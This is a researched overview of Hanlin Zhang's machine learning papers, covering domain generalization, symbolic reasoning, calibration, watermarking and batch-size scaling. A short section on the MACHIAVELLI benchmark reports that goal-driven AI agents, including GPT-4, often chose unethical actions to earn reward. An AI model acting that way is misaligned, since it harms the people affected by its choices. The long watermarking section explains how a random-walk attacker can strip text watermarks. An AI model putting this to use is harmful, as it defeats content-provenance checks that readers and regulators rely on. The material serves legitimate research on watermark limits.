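# Hanlin Zhang, machine learning researcher: work at Carnegie Mellon and Harvard

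## Early research with Eric Xing's group, 2020 to 2023

Hanlin Zhang is a machine learning researcher who worked with Eric Xing's group at Carnegie Mellon University and then began a computer science PhD at Harvard. Zhang's best-known work is the first-author paper *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023). *Watermarks in the Sand* proves that, under stated assumptions, strong watermarks for generative models are impossible. A watermark is a hidden statistical signal in a model's output, and it is strong if no attacker with limited computing power can remove it without clearly lowering the output's quality. Other researchers share Zhang's name, and the computer science bibliography DBLP lists this one as *Hanlin Zhang 0002*. Zhang's papers range from image recognition and logical reasoning to privacy and the training of language models.

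Some terms recur throughout that work. A language model is a neural network, a very large adjustable mathematical function, that produces or fills in text. In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Post-training then adapts the model to its uses, either by fine-tuning on examples or by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Researchers usually measure training computation in FLOPs, or arithmetic operations. They compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Calibration, unlike accuracy, measures how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives a hundred answers with 70% confidence each, about seventy are correct.

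### Study and first papers

Zhang studied computer science at South China University of Technology in Guangzhou. According to an undated CV by Zhang, apparently from late 2020, the bachelor's degree began in September 2017 and was expected to end in 2021. The CV also lists research posts at the University of Alberta between April and October 2019, a research assistantship under Xing from November 2019, and an internship from February 2020 at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. Zhang therefore began working with Xing as an undergraduate. Xing had been a professor at Carnegie Mellon since June 2014 and became president of Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in January 2021 (Xing, 2022).

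An automated copy of Zhang's home page lists a master's degree in machine learning from Carnegie Mellon. Zhang's CV ends before that degree, and the papers name the university but not the programme. They still list Carnegie Mellon as Zhang's affiliation in May 2023, so the degree probably dates from between 2021 and 2023, but the exact dates and Xing's formal role in it are undocumented.

DBLP lists seven preprints that Zhang and Xing coauthored between 2020 and May 2023. The earliest, *Iterative Graph Self-Distillation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2020), describes a way to learn useful summaries of graphs that have no human labels. A graph is a network of nodes and links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. A "student" neural network learns to predict what a "teacher" neural network computes from an altered version of the same graph. The teacher is a running average of the student's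 past states.

A paper from Zhang's Mila internship, written without Xing, also dealt with scarce labels. In *Towards Interpretable Natural Language Understanding with Explanations as Latent Variables*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2020) trained one model to write explanations for labelled sentences and another to predict labels using those explanations, with each model improving the other in turn. For one dataset of 7,016 training sentences, they started with only 203 human explanations. Zhang was one of three equal first authors, who rolled a die to decide the order of their names.

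### Recognising images from unfamiliar domains

A classifier trained on photographs can fail on drawings of the same objects, often because it has learned a shortcut, such as a background that happened to accompany one class in the training images. Domain generalization aims to train a model on several kinds of data, called domains, so that it also works on a new kind. *Towards Principled Disentanglement for Domain Generalization* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2021) splits each image into a semantic code, meant to hold whatever makes the picture a dog or a guitar, and a variation code, meant to hold what can change without changing the label, such as colour or background. Hanlin Zhang shares first authorship with Yi-Fan Zhang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the paper appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2022.

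The method needs two encoders, one for each code, and a decoder that turns a pair of codes back into an image. Training takes an image *x* and a second image *x′*, and gives the decoder the semantic code of *x* together with the variation code of *x′*. The output has to stay close to *x*:

distance( *x*, *D*(*s*(*x*), *v*(*x′*)) ) ≤ γ

Here *s* and *v* are the encoders, *D* is the decoder and γ is a fixed margin. The semantic code must predict the label as accurately as possible while satisfying this constraint. If γ were zero, the decoder would have to return *x* exactly, whatever the second image *x′* was, and the variation code could contribute nothing. A positive γ lets *x′* change the picture's surface appearance to some extent.

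The algorithm minimizes the classification error plus a penalty, weighted by λ, for violating the constraint. It alternates between adjusting the networks to lower this sum and raising λ if the reconstructions still miss the margin. Unlike many rival methods, it does not need a record of which domain each training image came from, which can be expensive to collect. In an optional extension, the mixed images become new training examples, each with the label of the image that supplied the semantic code.

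The paper also includes a theorem that bounds the gap between the optimum of the ideal constrained problem and the optimum of the version that a computer can solve with finite networks and *n* training examples. One part of the bound shrinks as the networks approximate the ideal encoders and decoder more closely, and the other shrinks roughly as √(log *n* / *n*). The bound does not guarantee that the solution helps on an unseen domain, which depends on a separate assumption that the label follows from the semantic code alone.

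In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues held out one domain at a time, trained on the rest and measured accuracy on the held-out one. The natural comparison is plain training, which pools all the images and minimises the average error. An earlier evaluation had found that this strong baseline could beat many specialised methods.

| Dataset | What differs between domains | Plain training | Two-code method | With mixed images added |
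|---|---|---|---|---|
| RotatedMNIST | Angle of handwritten digits | 98.1% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| Camelyon17 | Medical centre supplying tissue images | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.9% |
| PACS | Art, cartoons, photos, sketches | 87.2% | 88.9% | 89.3% |
| VLCS | Source collection of photographs | 77.8% | 80.0% | 80.7% |

The gains are modest on average but larger where plain training did worst. In PACS, accuracy rose from 80.4% to 84.3% on sketches but fell from 97.6% to 97.2% on photos. The paper's claim that its method consistently outperforms all baselines is slightly too strong, because a method called CDANN averaged 80.2% on VLCS, just above the two-code method without mixed images. Each figure comes from only two repetitions. The researchers also chose every method's settings using validation data from the test domain, which would not be available for a truly unknown domain. This keeps the comparison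 even but probably raises all the scores.

The underlying idea is still in use. *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2025) also separates what domains share from what is specific to each, but uses an explicit probabilistic model in place of Zhang's constraint. It is little evidence that other researchers have adopted Zhang's particular algorithm.

### Joining a language model to trainable rules

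Zhang's main paper on reasoning also separates two jobs that a neural network normally does at once. Language models of the time read ordinary prose well but became unreliable when an answer needed several logical steps. *Improved Logical Reasoning of Language Models via Differentiable Symbolic Programming* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2023) uses a language model for the reading and a program that applies explicit rules for the deduction. Zhang and Jiani Huang of the University of Pennsylvania contributed equally.

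A family story shows how it works. The text mentions that Dorothy went to her brother Rich's birthday party, and elsewhere it suggests that a certain girl is Rich's daughter. The question is how the girl is related to Dorothy, which the story never states. The language model reads a few sentences at a time and assigns a probability to each possible relation between each pair of people. Suppose it gives 0.9 to "Rich is Dorothy's brother" and 0.8 to "the girl is Rich's daughter". The rule program contains the rule that a brother's daughter is a niece, and multiplies:

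0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

The girl is therefore Dorothy's niece with probability 0.72. Longer chains require repeating this step, and an approximate counting procedure combines the probabilities when several chains lead to the same conclusion.

Training uses only the final answer, "niece", without labels for the intermediate relations. This is possible because the program is differentiable, meaning that one can calculate how much the final probability would change if any earlier number changed slightly. In the example, a small increase in the "daughter" probability raises the result by 0.9 times as much, and a small increase in the "brother" probability raises it by 0.8 times as much. The training procedure uses these quantities to adjust both the language model and the weights of the rules.

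The 20 kinship terms allow 8,000 possible rules of the form "one's A's B is one's C". The researchers set the initial weights by asking a language model to fill in the last word. Even GPT-3, a much larger model from OpenAI, got only 62% of these right. After training, 70 of the 92 most heavily weighted rules were among the 92 that the researchers had written by hand. Some of the top-ranked rules have exceptions, such as the rule that a daughter's aunt is one's sister, which fails when the aunt is from the other parent's side.

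A further penalty discourages contradictions. If the model predicts that A is B's father, it should also predict that B is A's son or daughter. On CLUTRR, a benchmark of family stories, the full system answered 60.98% of questions correctly, compared with 51.48% without the consistency checks. Replacing the learnt rules with the handwritten ones raised accuracy only to 61.34%.

CLUTRR tested whether systems could extrapolate from training stories that needed two or three facts to reach the answer to test stories that needed up to ten. The combined system's accuracy fell as the chains of facts grew longer, but more slowly than that of purely neural systems, and it beat every baseline on chains of four facts or more. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), against about 127 million for the combined system, but it scored 28.6% without examples and 25.6% when prompted to reason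 step by step. Zhang and colleagues included GPT-3 for completeness and considered the comparison unfair to their own system. In one respect it favoured their system, which had learnt from 10,000 CLUTRR examples, while GPT-3 had no training on the task. GPT-3 also lost marks for answers such as "stepdaughter" where the answer key had "daughter".

On a second benchmark, DBpedia-INF, the system scored 95.87%, compared with 72.59% for RuleBert, a language model fine-tuned on rules and facts. The paper's text reports a 37% advantage, but its scores differ by 23 percentage points, or 32% in relative terms.

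Most of the remaining errors came from the language model's reading of the text rather than from the deduction. When the researchers supplied the correct relations directly, the rule learner scored 98.81% on chains of four to ten facts. The language model identified single relations correctly 84.69% of the time, and once took a father-daughter dance as evidence of a marriage. If such mistakes were independent, the model would read every fact correctly about 72% of the time for a chain of two and 19% of the time for a chain of ten.

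There is little evidence of later influence. *Can Large Language Models Act as Symbolic Reasoners?* (2024) cites the paper, and Zhang and Xing returned to symbolic checks on reasoning in another 2024 publication. The margin over GPT-3 no longer indicates how much a rule program would add to a current model, because GPT-3 is now several generations old.

### Ethical behaviour, calibration and a statement on safety

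Zhang also had a smaller part in the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which Alexander Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023 to test how AI agents behave when they pursue goals. It places an agent in text-based stories, where the agent earns reward for reaching goals and picks actions from a menu that includes unethical ones. According to the survey *AI Deception* (2023), agents trained by reinforcement learning without ethical guardrails were the best at achieving their goals and also behaved unethically most often. Language models such as GPT-4 also showed a sharp trade-off between achieving goals and behaving ethically. Zhang was eighth of ten authors on the preprint and seventh of nine on the conference version in DBLP's listing, so the benchmark is poor evidence of Zhang's own research direction.

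A study that Zhang wrote as first author with researchers at Stanford and IBM is better evidence. In *A Closer Look at the Calibration of Differentially Private Learners*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) found that a standard method of protecting the privacy of training data makes classifiers overconfident. They also found that rescaling the classifiers' confidence afterwards reduces calibration error 3.1-fold on average across seven tasks.

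Privacy and calibration both reappear in Zhang's one public statement about AI safety from this period, a profile for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Community*. The community is a network of researchers who want AI to remain safe and beneficial, even if it comes to exceed human ability at essentially all tasks. Members can present their research, apply for travel support and receive invitations to workshops. The profile is undated, but Zhang was on the public member list by April 2024.

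In the profile, Zhang explained an interest in existential safety, a term that normally refers to threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, by discussing models already in use. Zhang wrote that training on vast and varied data makes these models capable across many tasks but creates problems of trustworthiness that span "robustness, privacy, fairness, calibration, and interpretability". As examples of relevant research, Zhang named finding and reducing problematic behaviour in models that help make consequential decisions, and using language to give models better habits of reasoning. Zhang did not mention human extinction or estimate its likelihood in the statement, and membership of the community does not show what Zhang thinks about it.

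## The move to Harvard and the limits of watermarking, 2023 to 2026

Zhang moved from Carnegie Mellon to Harvard between May and November 2023, judging by the affiliations on papers from those months, so the PhD probably began that autumn. No first-hand source confirms the start date or names Zhang's adviser. The adviser is most likely Sham Kakade, a Harvard professor of computer science and statistics whom DBLP lists as a co-author of Zhang's later papers. Kakade also co-directs the Kempner Institute, a Harvard centre for research on natural and artificial intelligence, according to the Kakade group's website.

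Zhang's first major paper at Harvard was *Watermarks in the Sand*, which Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) released as a preprint in November. Two co-authors, Benjamin Edelman and the computer scientist Boaz Barak, were also at Harvard. The others were Danilo Francati and Giuseppe Ateniese, then at George Mason University, and Daniele Venturi of Sapienza University of Rome. In the version for the machine learning conference ICML, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2024) acknowledged computing resources from the Kempner Institute and an Eric and Susan Dunn Graduate Fellowship for Zhang.

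### What a watermark has to survive

A language model usually has several reasonable choices for the next word and picks one partly at random. A text watermark ties some of that randomness to a secret key. In one well-known design, by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the key marks part of the vocabulary as "green" before each word, and the model slightly favours green words. If half the vocabulary is green each time, a 200-word text by a human would contain about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of about 7. A text with 140 green words is more than five standard deviations above that average, which is strong evidence that the watermarked model wrote it.

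Zhang and colleagues define a watermarking scheme as a pair of algorithms. The first takes a model and produces a secret key *k* and a watermarked version of the model. The second is a detector, which takes the key, a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, and returns yes or no. The scheme has a false positive rate of ε if, for every fixed prompt and answer,

Pr over *k* [ Detect( *k*, *x*, *y* ) = yes ] ≤ ε

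The text stays fixed here and only the key is random, so a designer can guarantee a low false-positive rate without knowing anything about how people write. At a rate of 1%, a university that checked 10,000 honest essays could expect up to 100 false accusations.

A watermark can have a low error rate on untouched text and still be easy to remove. For example, a model could end every answer with a sentence stating that AI wrote it, but anyone could delete that sentence. A weak watermark survives a specified set of changes, such as replacing a limited share of the words, while a strong one has to survive any feasible change that preserves the text's quality.

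Quality in this definition means how well an answer fits the prompt, so a new answer may differ in meaning from the original. For example, a student who wants to hide the use of AI needs an essay that would get the same grade, not a paraphrase of the first one. Zhang and colleagues argue that a general result requires this definition. If a prompt asks for a story, the model can hide its watermark in the characters' names, and an attacker who had to keep the names might be unable to remove it.

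### The two assumptions

The theorem assumes that the attacker can check quality, using a function that gives any answer a score between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues defend this assumption with the heuristic that verification is easier than generation, so a model that can write a good essay should also be able to recognise one. They state that they have no proof of this.

The theorem also assumes that there are many good answers and that small changes connect them. An attacker who makes one small change at a time, and keeps only answers above some level of quality, must be able to get from any such answer to any other without being stuck in a fixed cycle. Small changes may often damage an answer, as long as they preserve its quality with some minimum probability, because the attacker can discard the failures.

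In slides for a talk at the University of Pennsylvania, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues illustrate this with two prompts. A request for advice on research has many good answers, but a question about who is president of the United States has only one. No watermark is possible in the second case either, because the model has no choices in which to hide a signal. The same limit affects watermarks now in use. Daring Fireball's *Follow-Up Thoughts on Watermarking Schemes for AI-Generated Text* quotes an explanation from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, that code generally carries less of the company's watermark because it often has to be exact.

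### Why the signal disappears

In the proof, an attacker starts at a watermarked answer and moves at random among answers that are at least as good. After enough steps, the attacker's position no longer depends on the starting answer and follows a fixed probability distribution π, which depends only on how the good answers connect to each other. The attacker never uses the key, so π does not depend on the key.

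The false positive rate limits the chance of detection for each fixed answer, so it also limits the average over answers drawn from π:

Pr[ final answer flagged ] = Σ π(*y*) · Pr over *k* [ Detect( *k*, *x*, *y* ) = yes ] ≤ ε

For example, suppose that a prompt has 1,000 good answers, that the walk is equally likely to end at any of them, and that the key marks 10 as watermarked. The attacker starts at one of those 10 but has only a 1% chance of ending at one of them, the same as someone who picked a good answer at random without seeing the watermarked one. A more sophisticated detector would not help, because the argument depends only on the detector's false positive rate.

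The mixing time is the number of steps the walk needs before its position is nearly independent of where it started. The number of changes the attacker must try is proportional to the mixing time divided by the probability that a change preserves quality. If half of all changes preserve quality, each step takes two attempts on average.

The starting answer's quality complicates the proof, because it determines which points stay on the map. The simplified theorem assumes good connections only when the quality threshold is at or above the median for the model's answers. About half of the watermarked answers meet that condition, and the theorem guarantees nothing for the others. The attacker's probability of success is therefore at least about

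(1 − ε) / 2

With a false positive rate of 1%, this is 0.99 / 2, or 49.5%. The factor of one half reflects how much the theorem assumes, and does not mean that half of all watermarks would survive.

The full theorem replaces the median with a percentile that can be as low as one likes. If the connections also hold for all but the worst tenth of answers, the same reasoning gives about 0.9 × 0.99, or 89%. Lowering the percentile further brings the figure close to 99%, the most an attacker without the key can expect. A lower percentile requires a stronger assumption, because the map must stay connected at more levels of quality.

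When Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on three text watermarks and two image watermarks, average detection fell below the usual threshold for all five, with a minor loss of quality according to GPT-4.

### Advice to regulators

The Kempner Institute published *Watermarking in the Sand*, a summary for a wider audience, on 9 November 2023. In it, Edelman, Zhang and Barak (2023) urged regulators to base future rules on a realistic view of what watermarks can achieve. A US executive order had just defined watermarking as embedding information that is "typically difficult to remove", and the ICML version of the paper opens with that definition.

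The researchers thought weak watermarks could still help developers avoid accidentally training on AI-generated text, and could make cheating or misinformation less convenient. They did not expect any watermark to stop a determined attacker. To counter disinformation, they thought verifying where content came from, for instance with cryptography, was often more important than establishing whether AI produced it.

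Edelman and colleagues also predicted that the balance would shift further towards attackers. More capable models are better at judging and varying text, which makes both assumptions easier to meet, but they do not make a watermark easier to hide. A verdict on quality can also be just "yes" or "no", which is too short to carry a watermark, so an attacker could get useful verdicts even from a watermarked model.

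### Testing the assumptions

The main challenge came from Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Los Angeles. In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL, they tested the assumptions on three text watermarks.

They first tested whether the walk erases all trace of its starting text. They took two answers to the same prompt, made a long series of small changes to one of them, and asked a language model which answer the result came from. If the walk had fully mixed, the model could only have guessed. It identified the origin in 98.84% of 4,555 tests, and stronger models identified it in the remaining 53. The final score of 100% is inflated because only the failures were retried, but even the first score is far above chance.

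This is good evidence that the walks had not mixed, but weaker evidence that watermarks survive, because a text can lose its watermark long before it loses all resemblance to the original. About a quarter of the attacked texts in the same study lost their watermarks.

The researchers then compared automatic judges of quality with human judgements of 795 altered texts. The best judge had an F1 score of 77.4%, a measure that combines false alarms and missed cases. The paper's abstract incorrectly calls this accuracy. Mistakes accumulate over a long walk. If 1% of accepted changes did lasting damage, only 37% of texts would be undamaged after 100 accepted changes. The best judge was too expensive for the full attacks, so the researchers used one that scored 69.8%.

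On average, the attacks removed the watermark from 26.1% of texts. Human reviewers compared a sample of these with the originals and judged about 40% at least as good, which reduced the success rate to 10.5%. That average covers 21 combinations of watermark and type of change, with results between 0% and 49%. A real attacker would look for the most effective combination, so the average probably understates the risk. The 49% figure is uncertain because it depends on volunteers' judgements of only 20 texts.

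The results differ from Zhang's partly because the two studies measured success differently. Zhang and colleagues reported average detection scores and used GPT-4 to assess quality. An average can fall below the threshold while many individual texts stay above it. Harel-Canada and colleagues counted each text separately and asked people about quality, which is closer to what a student or a propagandist would need to know.

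### How the theorem and the low success rate fit together

The theorem guarantees the stated probability of success only if the attacker has a perfect judge, a well-connected map and enough steps. The experiments used imperfect judges and stopped after a limited number of steps, so their low success rate does not contradict the theorem. But the low rate shows that the theorem was a poor guide to what this kind of attack could achieve with the models of the time.

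The theorem puts no practical limit on the number of steps an attack needs. A standard upper bound on the mixing time grows in proportion to 1 / (1 − *g*), where *g* is a number between 0 and 1 that is close to 1 when the map has bottlenecks. This factor is 10 when *g* is 0.9 and 1,000 when *g* is 0.999. Nobody can calculate *g* for realistic text, because there are too many possible answers. An attack can therefore be efficient relative to the mixing time, which is the theorem's standard, and still take too long to be useful.

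Small changes may also fail to connect all the good responses to a prompt. Harel-Canada and colleagues give the example of a prompt for a story, to which *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings* would both be excellent responses. Changing one into the other a little at a time would probably produce a muddle halfway. Zhang and colleagues had already argued that watermarking itself requires many good answers, which is true, but it does not require small changes to connect them. A model can write either story from scratch, whereas the attacker in the proof has to turn one into the other gradually. This gap in the argument may matter less in practice, since small changes to *Star Wars* could produce many good versions without the watermark.

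The prediction that attackers will benefit as models improve is harder to assess from one study. The UCLA experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers acknowledged that cheap reasoning models might become good enough judges, so their 10.5% is weak evidence about attackers in late 2026. They also found that some judges with top scores on a general benchmark did worse at this task than simpler ones, so progress in general ability may not carry over directly. They suggested that verification may be harder for language models than generation, and Zhang and other colleagues later compared the two abilities.

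The advice to regulators depends less on how this dispute ends. Even at the lower success rate, a missing watermark does not show that a person wrote a text, because someone could have removed the watermark or used a model without one. A watermark can still catch people who copy an answer without trying to disguise it.

### How much change a watermark can withstand

Zhang's theorem does not specify how much of an answer has to change before the signal disappears. Three of Zhang's co-authors, Francati, Venturi and Ateniese, later answered that question for an important family of watermarks. With two other researchers, Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, studied schemes that hide a coded string in a model's output. If the code has *q* possible symbols, no detector can reliably withstand random changes to more than this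 share of them:

1 − 1/*q*

For a code of zeros and ones, the limit is one half, because replacing every bit with the result of a coin toss changes about half of them and leaves a random string. A detector that still flagged the string would have to flag random strings in general, so it would produce too many false positives to be useful. With four symbols, a random replacement matches the original a quarter of the time, so the limit rises to three quarters. Francati and colleagues also constructed codes that survive any smaller share of changes, which proves that the limit is exact.

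This result needs no assumptions about judges or connected answers, but it does not guarantee that the output is still good after so many changes. The researchers note that removing a text watermark typically takes extensive edits that alter the content. Image watermarks can be more fragile. In one recent scheme, a single routine edit scrambled about half of the hidden bits and erased the watermark, though the picture still looked intact.

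Cryptographers can prove that watermarks survive below such limits. Their main tool is the pseudorandom code, a string that looks random without the key but that the key holder can recognise even after errors. According to *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026), earlier codes withstood insertions, deletions and substitutions affecting a fixed share of the text, but they needed a large set of symbols, which in practice meant that the model's word choices had to be quite unpredictable.

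Mazor, Morgan and Pass relax that requirement in *Can We Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026). Their scheme needs only a fixed share of the words to be about as unpredictable as a coin toss. The watermark survives random substitution of any share of the words below one half, if a standard problem in cryptography is as hard as researchers believe. If an attacker chooses where to insert, delete and replace words, the guarantee covers a much smaller share and depends on a newer, less established assumption.

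These schemes are consistent with Zhang's theorem because they are weak watermarks in Zhang's sense. They guarantee that the watermark survives only up to a set amount of change, whereas the attacker in the theorem may rewrite the whole answer.

### Text watermarks in use

Companies have begun to use text watermarks despite these limits. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-detectable form. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* states that the company has signed the related code of practice and that Claude models launched in the EU from 2 August 2026 will mark their text. According to United Nations University, the marking applies worldwide but does not yet cover older models. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) reports that Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text,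 a Google DeepMind method that subtly influences word choice. Anthropic has acknowledged that detection may fail if a text is short, heavily rewritten or mixed with other writing, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). The detector may also flag a person's own writing if Claude only proofread or translated it.

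## Studies of pre-training and self-improvement, 2023 to 2024

Between December 2023 and December 2024, Zhang's research moved from whether people can trust language models towards how developers train them. Much of it was joint work with researchers at Amazon. DBLP lists Dean Foster and Udaya Ghai, both of the company, as co-authors of three and two papers from this period, respectively. Himabindu Lakkaraju of Harvard co-wrote two papers, one on calibration and one on data leakage.

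### From trustworthiness to training data

The first of these papers continued Zhang's earlier work on calibration. It examined in-context learning, in which people adapt a language model without retraining it by putting a few solved examples in the prompt. In *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (2023), Hanlin Zhang, the first author, and colleagues found that the first few examples tend to make a model's confidence less reliable, and that calibration improves only as more are added. Fine-tuning a model or asking it to reason step by step could also worsen its calibration. Adjusting the confidence afterwards consistently reduced calibration error, as it had in Zhang's study of privacy. A developer who looks only at accuracy could choose a prompt that makes the model's confidence misleading.

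Zhang was second author of two related papers in 2024. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* addresses models' tendency to treat material differently depending on its position in the prompt. *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans* concerns the leakage of stored text from systems in which a model looks up documents before answering.

Zhang's work on pre-training began with the choice of data. In *CoLoR-Filter* (2024), David Brandfonbrener, Zhang and three others select text by comparing the losses of two small models, meaning how badly each predicts a text. One model has had only general training, and the other was trained further on examples of a target task. The filter keeps the texts on which the second model improves most over the first, because they probably resemble the task. Results kept improving even when the filter chose only one text in 64, and the texts chosen using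 the small models also helped models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. The filter does not check that the chosen texts are varied, and the researchers left open whether this does harm. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) supports the general aim, though not this particular method. Zhang was also 27th of 59 authors on DataComp-LM (2024), a large collaboration on finding better training sets.

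### Why larger batches stop saving time

At each step of a language model's training, the training program measures the model's errors on a batch of text and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce them. Processors can split a batch, so twice as many can handle a batch twice as large in about the same time. The larger batch also gives a better estimate of which adjustment to make. As long as batches are small, doubling their size halves the number of steps, so training takes half the time for the same total computation.

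Once a batch is large enough to give a good estimate, adding more text to it helps little. The model still needs many adjustments, which must happen one after another even with more processors.

Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, set out to measure where the benefit runs out. Zhang is first author of the paper, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. Suppose that a model can reach a given loss with *D* tokens (words or pieces of words) at the most efficient batch size. If larger batches of *B* tokens wasted nothing, the model would need *D* / *B* steps. The critical batch size is the largest *B* for which

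steps needed ≤ 1.2 × *D* / *B*

At that size, training takes 20% more steps than it would with perfect scaling, and therefore 20% more computation.

The team trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters on C4, a collection of web text. For the model with 302 million parameters, they fitted this curve, in which *B* counts sequences of 512 tokens:

steps = 2,095 + 11,383,270 / *B*

The table works it out for five batch sizes, taking 256 sequences as the efficient starting point, as the researchers did.

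| Batch size (sequences) | Steps with perfect scaling | Steps needed | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 46,561 | 46,561 | 0% |
| 512 | 23,281 | 24,328 | 4.5% |
| 1,024 | 11,640 | 13,212 | 13.5% |
| 2,048 | 5,820 | 7,654 | 31.5% |
| 4,096 | 2,910 | 4,874 | 67.5% |

The critical batch size for this model is about 1,394 sequences, where the extra steps reach 20%. Raising the batch size from 256 to 1,024 sequences cuts the number of steps by 72% and uses 13.5% more computation, while raising it from 2,048 to 4,096 cuts steps by only 36% and uses 27% more. Training takes at least 2,095 steps at any batch size.

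### Data matters more than model size

Developers usually train larger models on more data. When Zhang and colleagues did this, the critical batch size rose from about 745 sequences for the smallest model to about 2,530 for the largest. To find out whether model size or data caused the rise, they varied one at a time. They compared models of different sizes on the same 3.07 billion tokens, and they trained the 302-million-parameter model on between about a quarter and four times the usual amount of data.

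According to the fitted curves, training on ten times as much data multiplies the critical batch size by 10^0.47, or almost 3, while making the model ten times as large multiplies it by only 10^0.087, or about 1.2. Developers who train on more data can therefore use more processors at once without much waste, but they gain little of this benefit from enlarging the model alone.

These measurements were hard to make because developers normally shrink the adjustments during training on a schedule that requires knowing the number of steps in advance, and the number of steps was what the researchers were trying to find. They instead kept the adjustments at a constant size after a warm-up and tested a running average of the model's parameters, which worked about as well as the usual schedules.

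They also offered a theoretical explanation. Under suitable conditions, very wide neural networks all learn in nearly the same way, so making them even wider should not change the critical batch size. They also proved that in a much simpler problem, fitting a linear formula to noisy data, the critical batch size can grow as a power of the amount of data. Neither result directly covers a realistic language model, and *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) notes that theory of this kind applies only to a very restricted setting.

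### Later evidence on batch size

Later work has supported the main finding, that the critical batch size depends on the amount of data and not on model size. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) found the same in *Power Lines*, using different data, a different training method and models of up to 3.3 billion parameters. Their exponent was 0.462, close to Zhang's 0.47, but it rose to about 0.5 when they included their larger runs. This difference matters for long extrapolations, because with a hundred times as much data, an exponent of 0.47 implies batches 8.7 times as large, while 0.5 implies ten times. *The Design Space of Tri-Modal Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for models that learn by filling in masked data.

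The absolute numbers transfer less well than the trend because they depend on definitions and units. *OpenGNS* (2026) explains that an older definition puts the critical batch size where efficiency falls below 50%, so that training needs twice the data rather than 20% more. For the model in the table, that gives about 5,400 sequences instead of 1,394. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* applies Zhang's formula, 22.91 × *D*^0.47, with both batch and data in tokens. The formula matches Zhang's forecasts only if the batch is in 512-token sequences and the data in millions of tokens, so the token version gives values almost 30% too high. The researchers who used it subtracted a 20% safety margin and then rounded down, which probably cancelled most of the error.

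Zhang's definition of critical batch size gives one number for a whole training run, but Merrill et al. (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, found that the critical batch size starts near zero, rises quickly and then levels off in models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. By starting with small batches and enlarging them during training, they trained the smaller model to a slightly lower loss with 43% fewer steps than the original run.

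*When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar limit in post-training. Increasing the batch size at first reduced the number of updates roughly in proportion, but the reduction was no longer proportional at batches of 2,048 and 4,096 prompts.

### Learning from one's own judgements

The watermark proof assumed that checking an answer is easier than producing one. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how far this holds when a language model checks its own answers, and whether the model can improve as a result. Yuda Song, of Carnegie Mellon and Amazon, is the first of six authors and Zhang is the second. This paper also appeared at ICLR in 2025.

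They studied a cycle in which a model writes many answers to each question and then scores them without seeing the correct answer. The researchers discard the low-scoring answers and fine-tune the model on the rest. The new model can then repeat the cycle.

Let *J*(*f*) be the average quality of the answers from a model *f*, which for maths problems is the share that are correct. Let *f*\_*g* stand for the same answers after a judge *g* has filtered them. The generation-verification gap is

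gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f*\_*g*) − *J*(*f*)

In self-improvement, *f* and *g* are the same model. Suppose the model answers a question 100 times and gets 60 right, then acts as judge and keeps 50 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. Of the 70 answers kept, 71.4% are correct, so the gap is 11.4 percentage points. The judge can make many mistakes and still help if it keeps right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. Retraining then improves the model by at least the gap, minus whatever the fine-tuning fails to reproduce.

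A strong model has less room to improve, so Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the largest possible gain. In the example, the gain is 11.4 out of a possible 40 points, a relative gap of 28.6%.

### How the gap grows with computation

The experiments covered seven series of models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. The researchers used versions that had only been pre-trained, because post-training might already include some self-improvement. Each model generated 128 answers per question and judged each answer once.

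On GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, the relative gap tended to grow with the FLOPs used in pre-training. When Qwen-1.5 models wrote a short justification before giving a score, the gap rose from about zero for the 0.5-billion-parameter model to 15% for the 72-billion one. Song and colleagues describe the growth as monotonic, but the gap was slightly smaller for the 7-billion model than for the 4-billion one. They conjecture that each tenfold increase in FLOPs adds a constant amount to the relative gap within a model family. The absolute gap shows no such trend, and neither did the post-trained Qwen models they tested, so the result is a poor basis for predicting how finished models will behave.

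The judging method also affects the results. A quicker method uses the probability that the model assigns to the word "Correct". For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model, one version of this method lowered accuracy by 5.6 points, while scoring with a justification raised it by 1.7. Combining the methods could help. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model, they gave gaps of 5.3 and 2.8 points separately, and 7.7 when an answer had to pass both.

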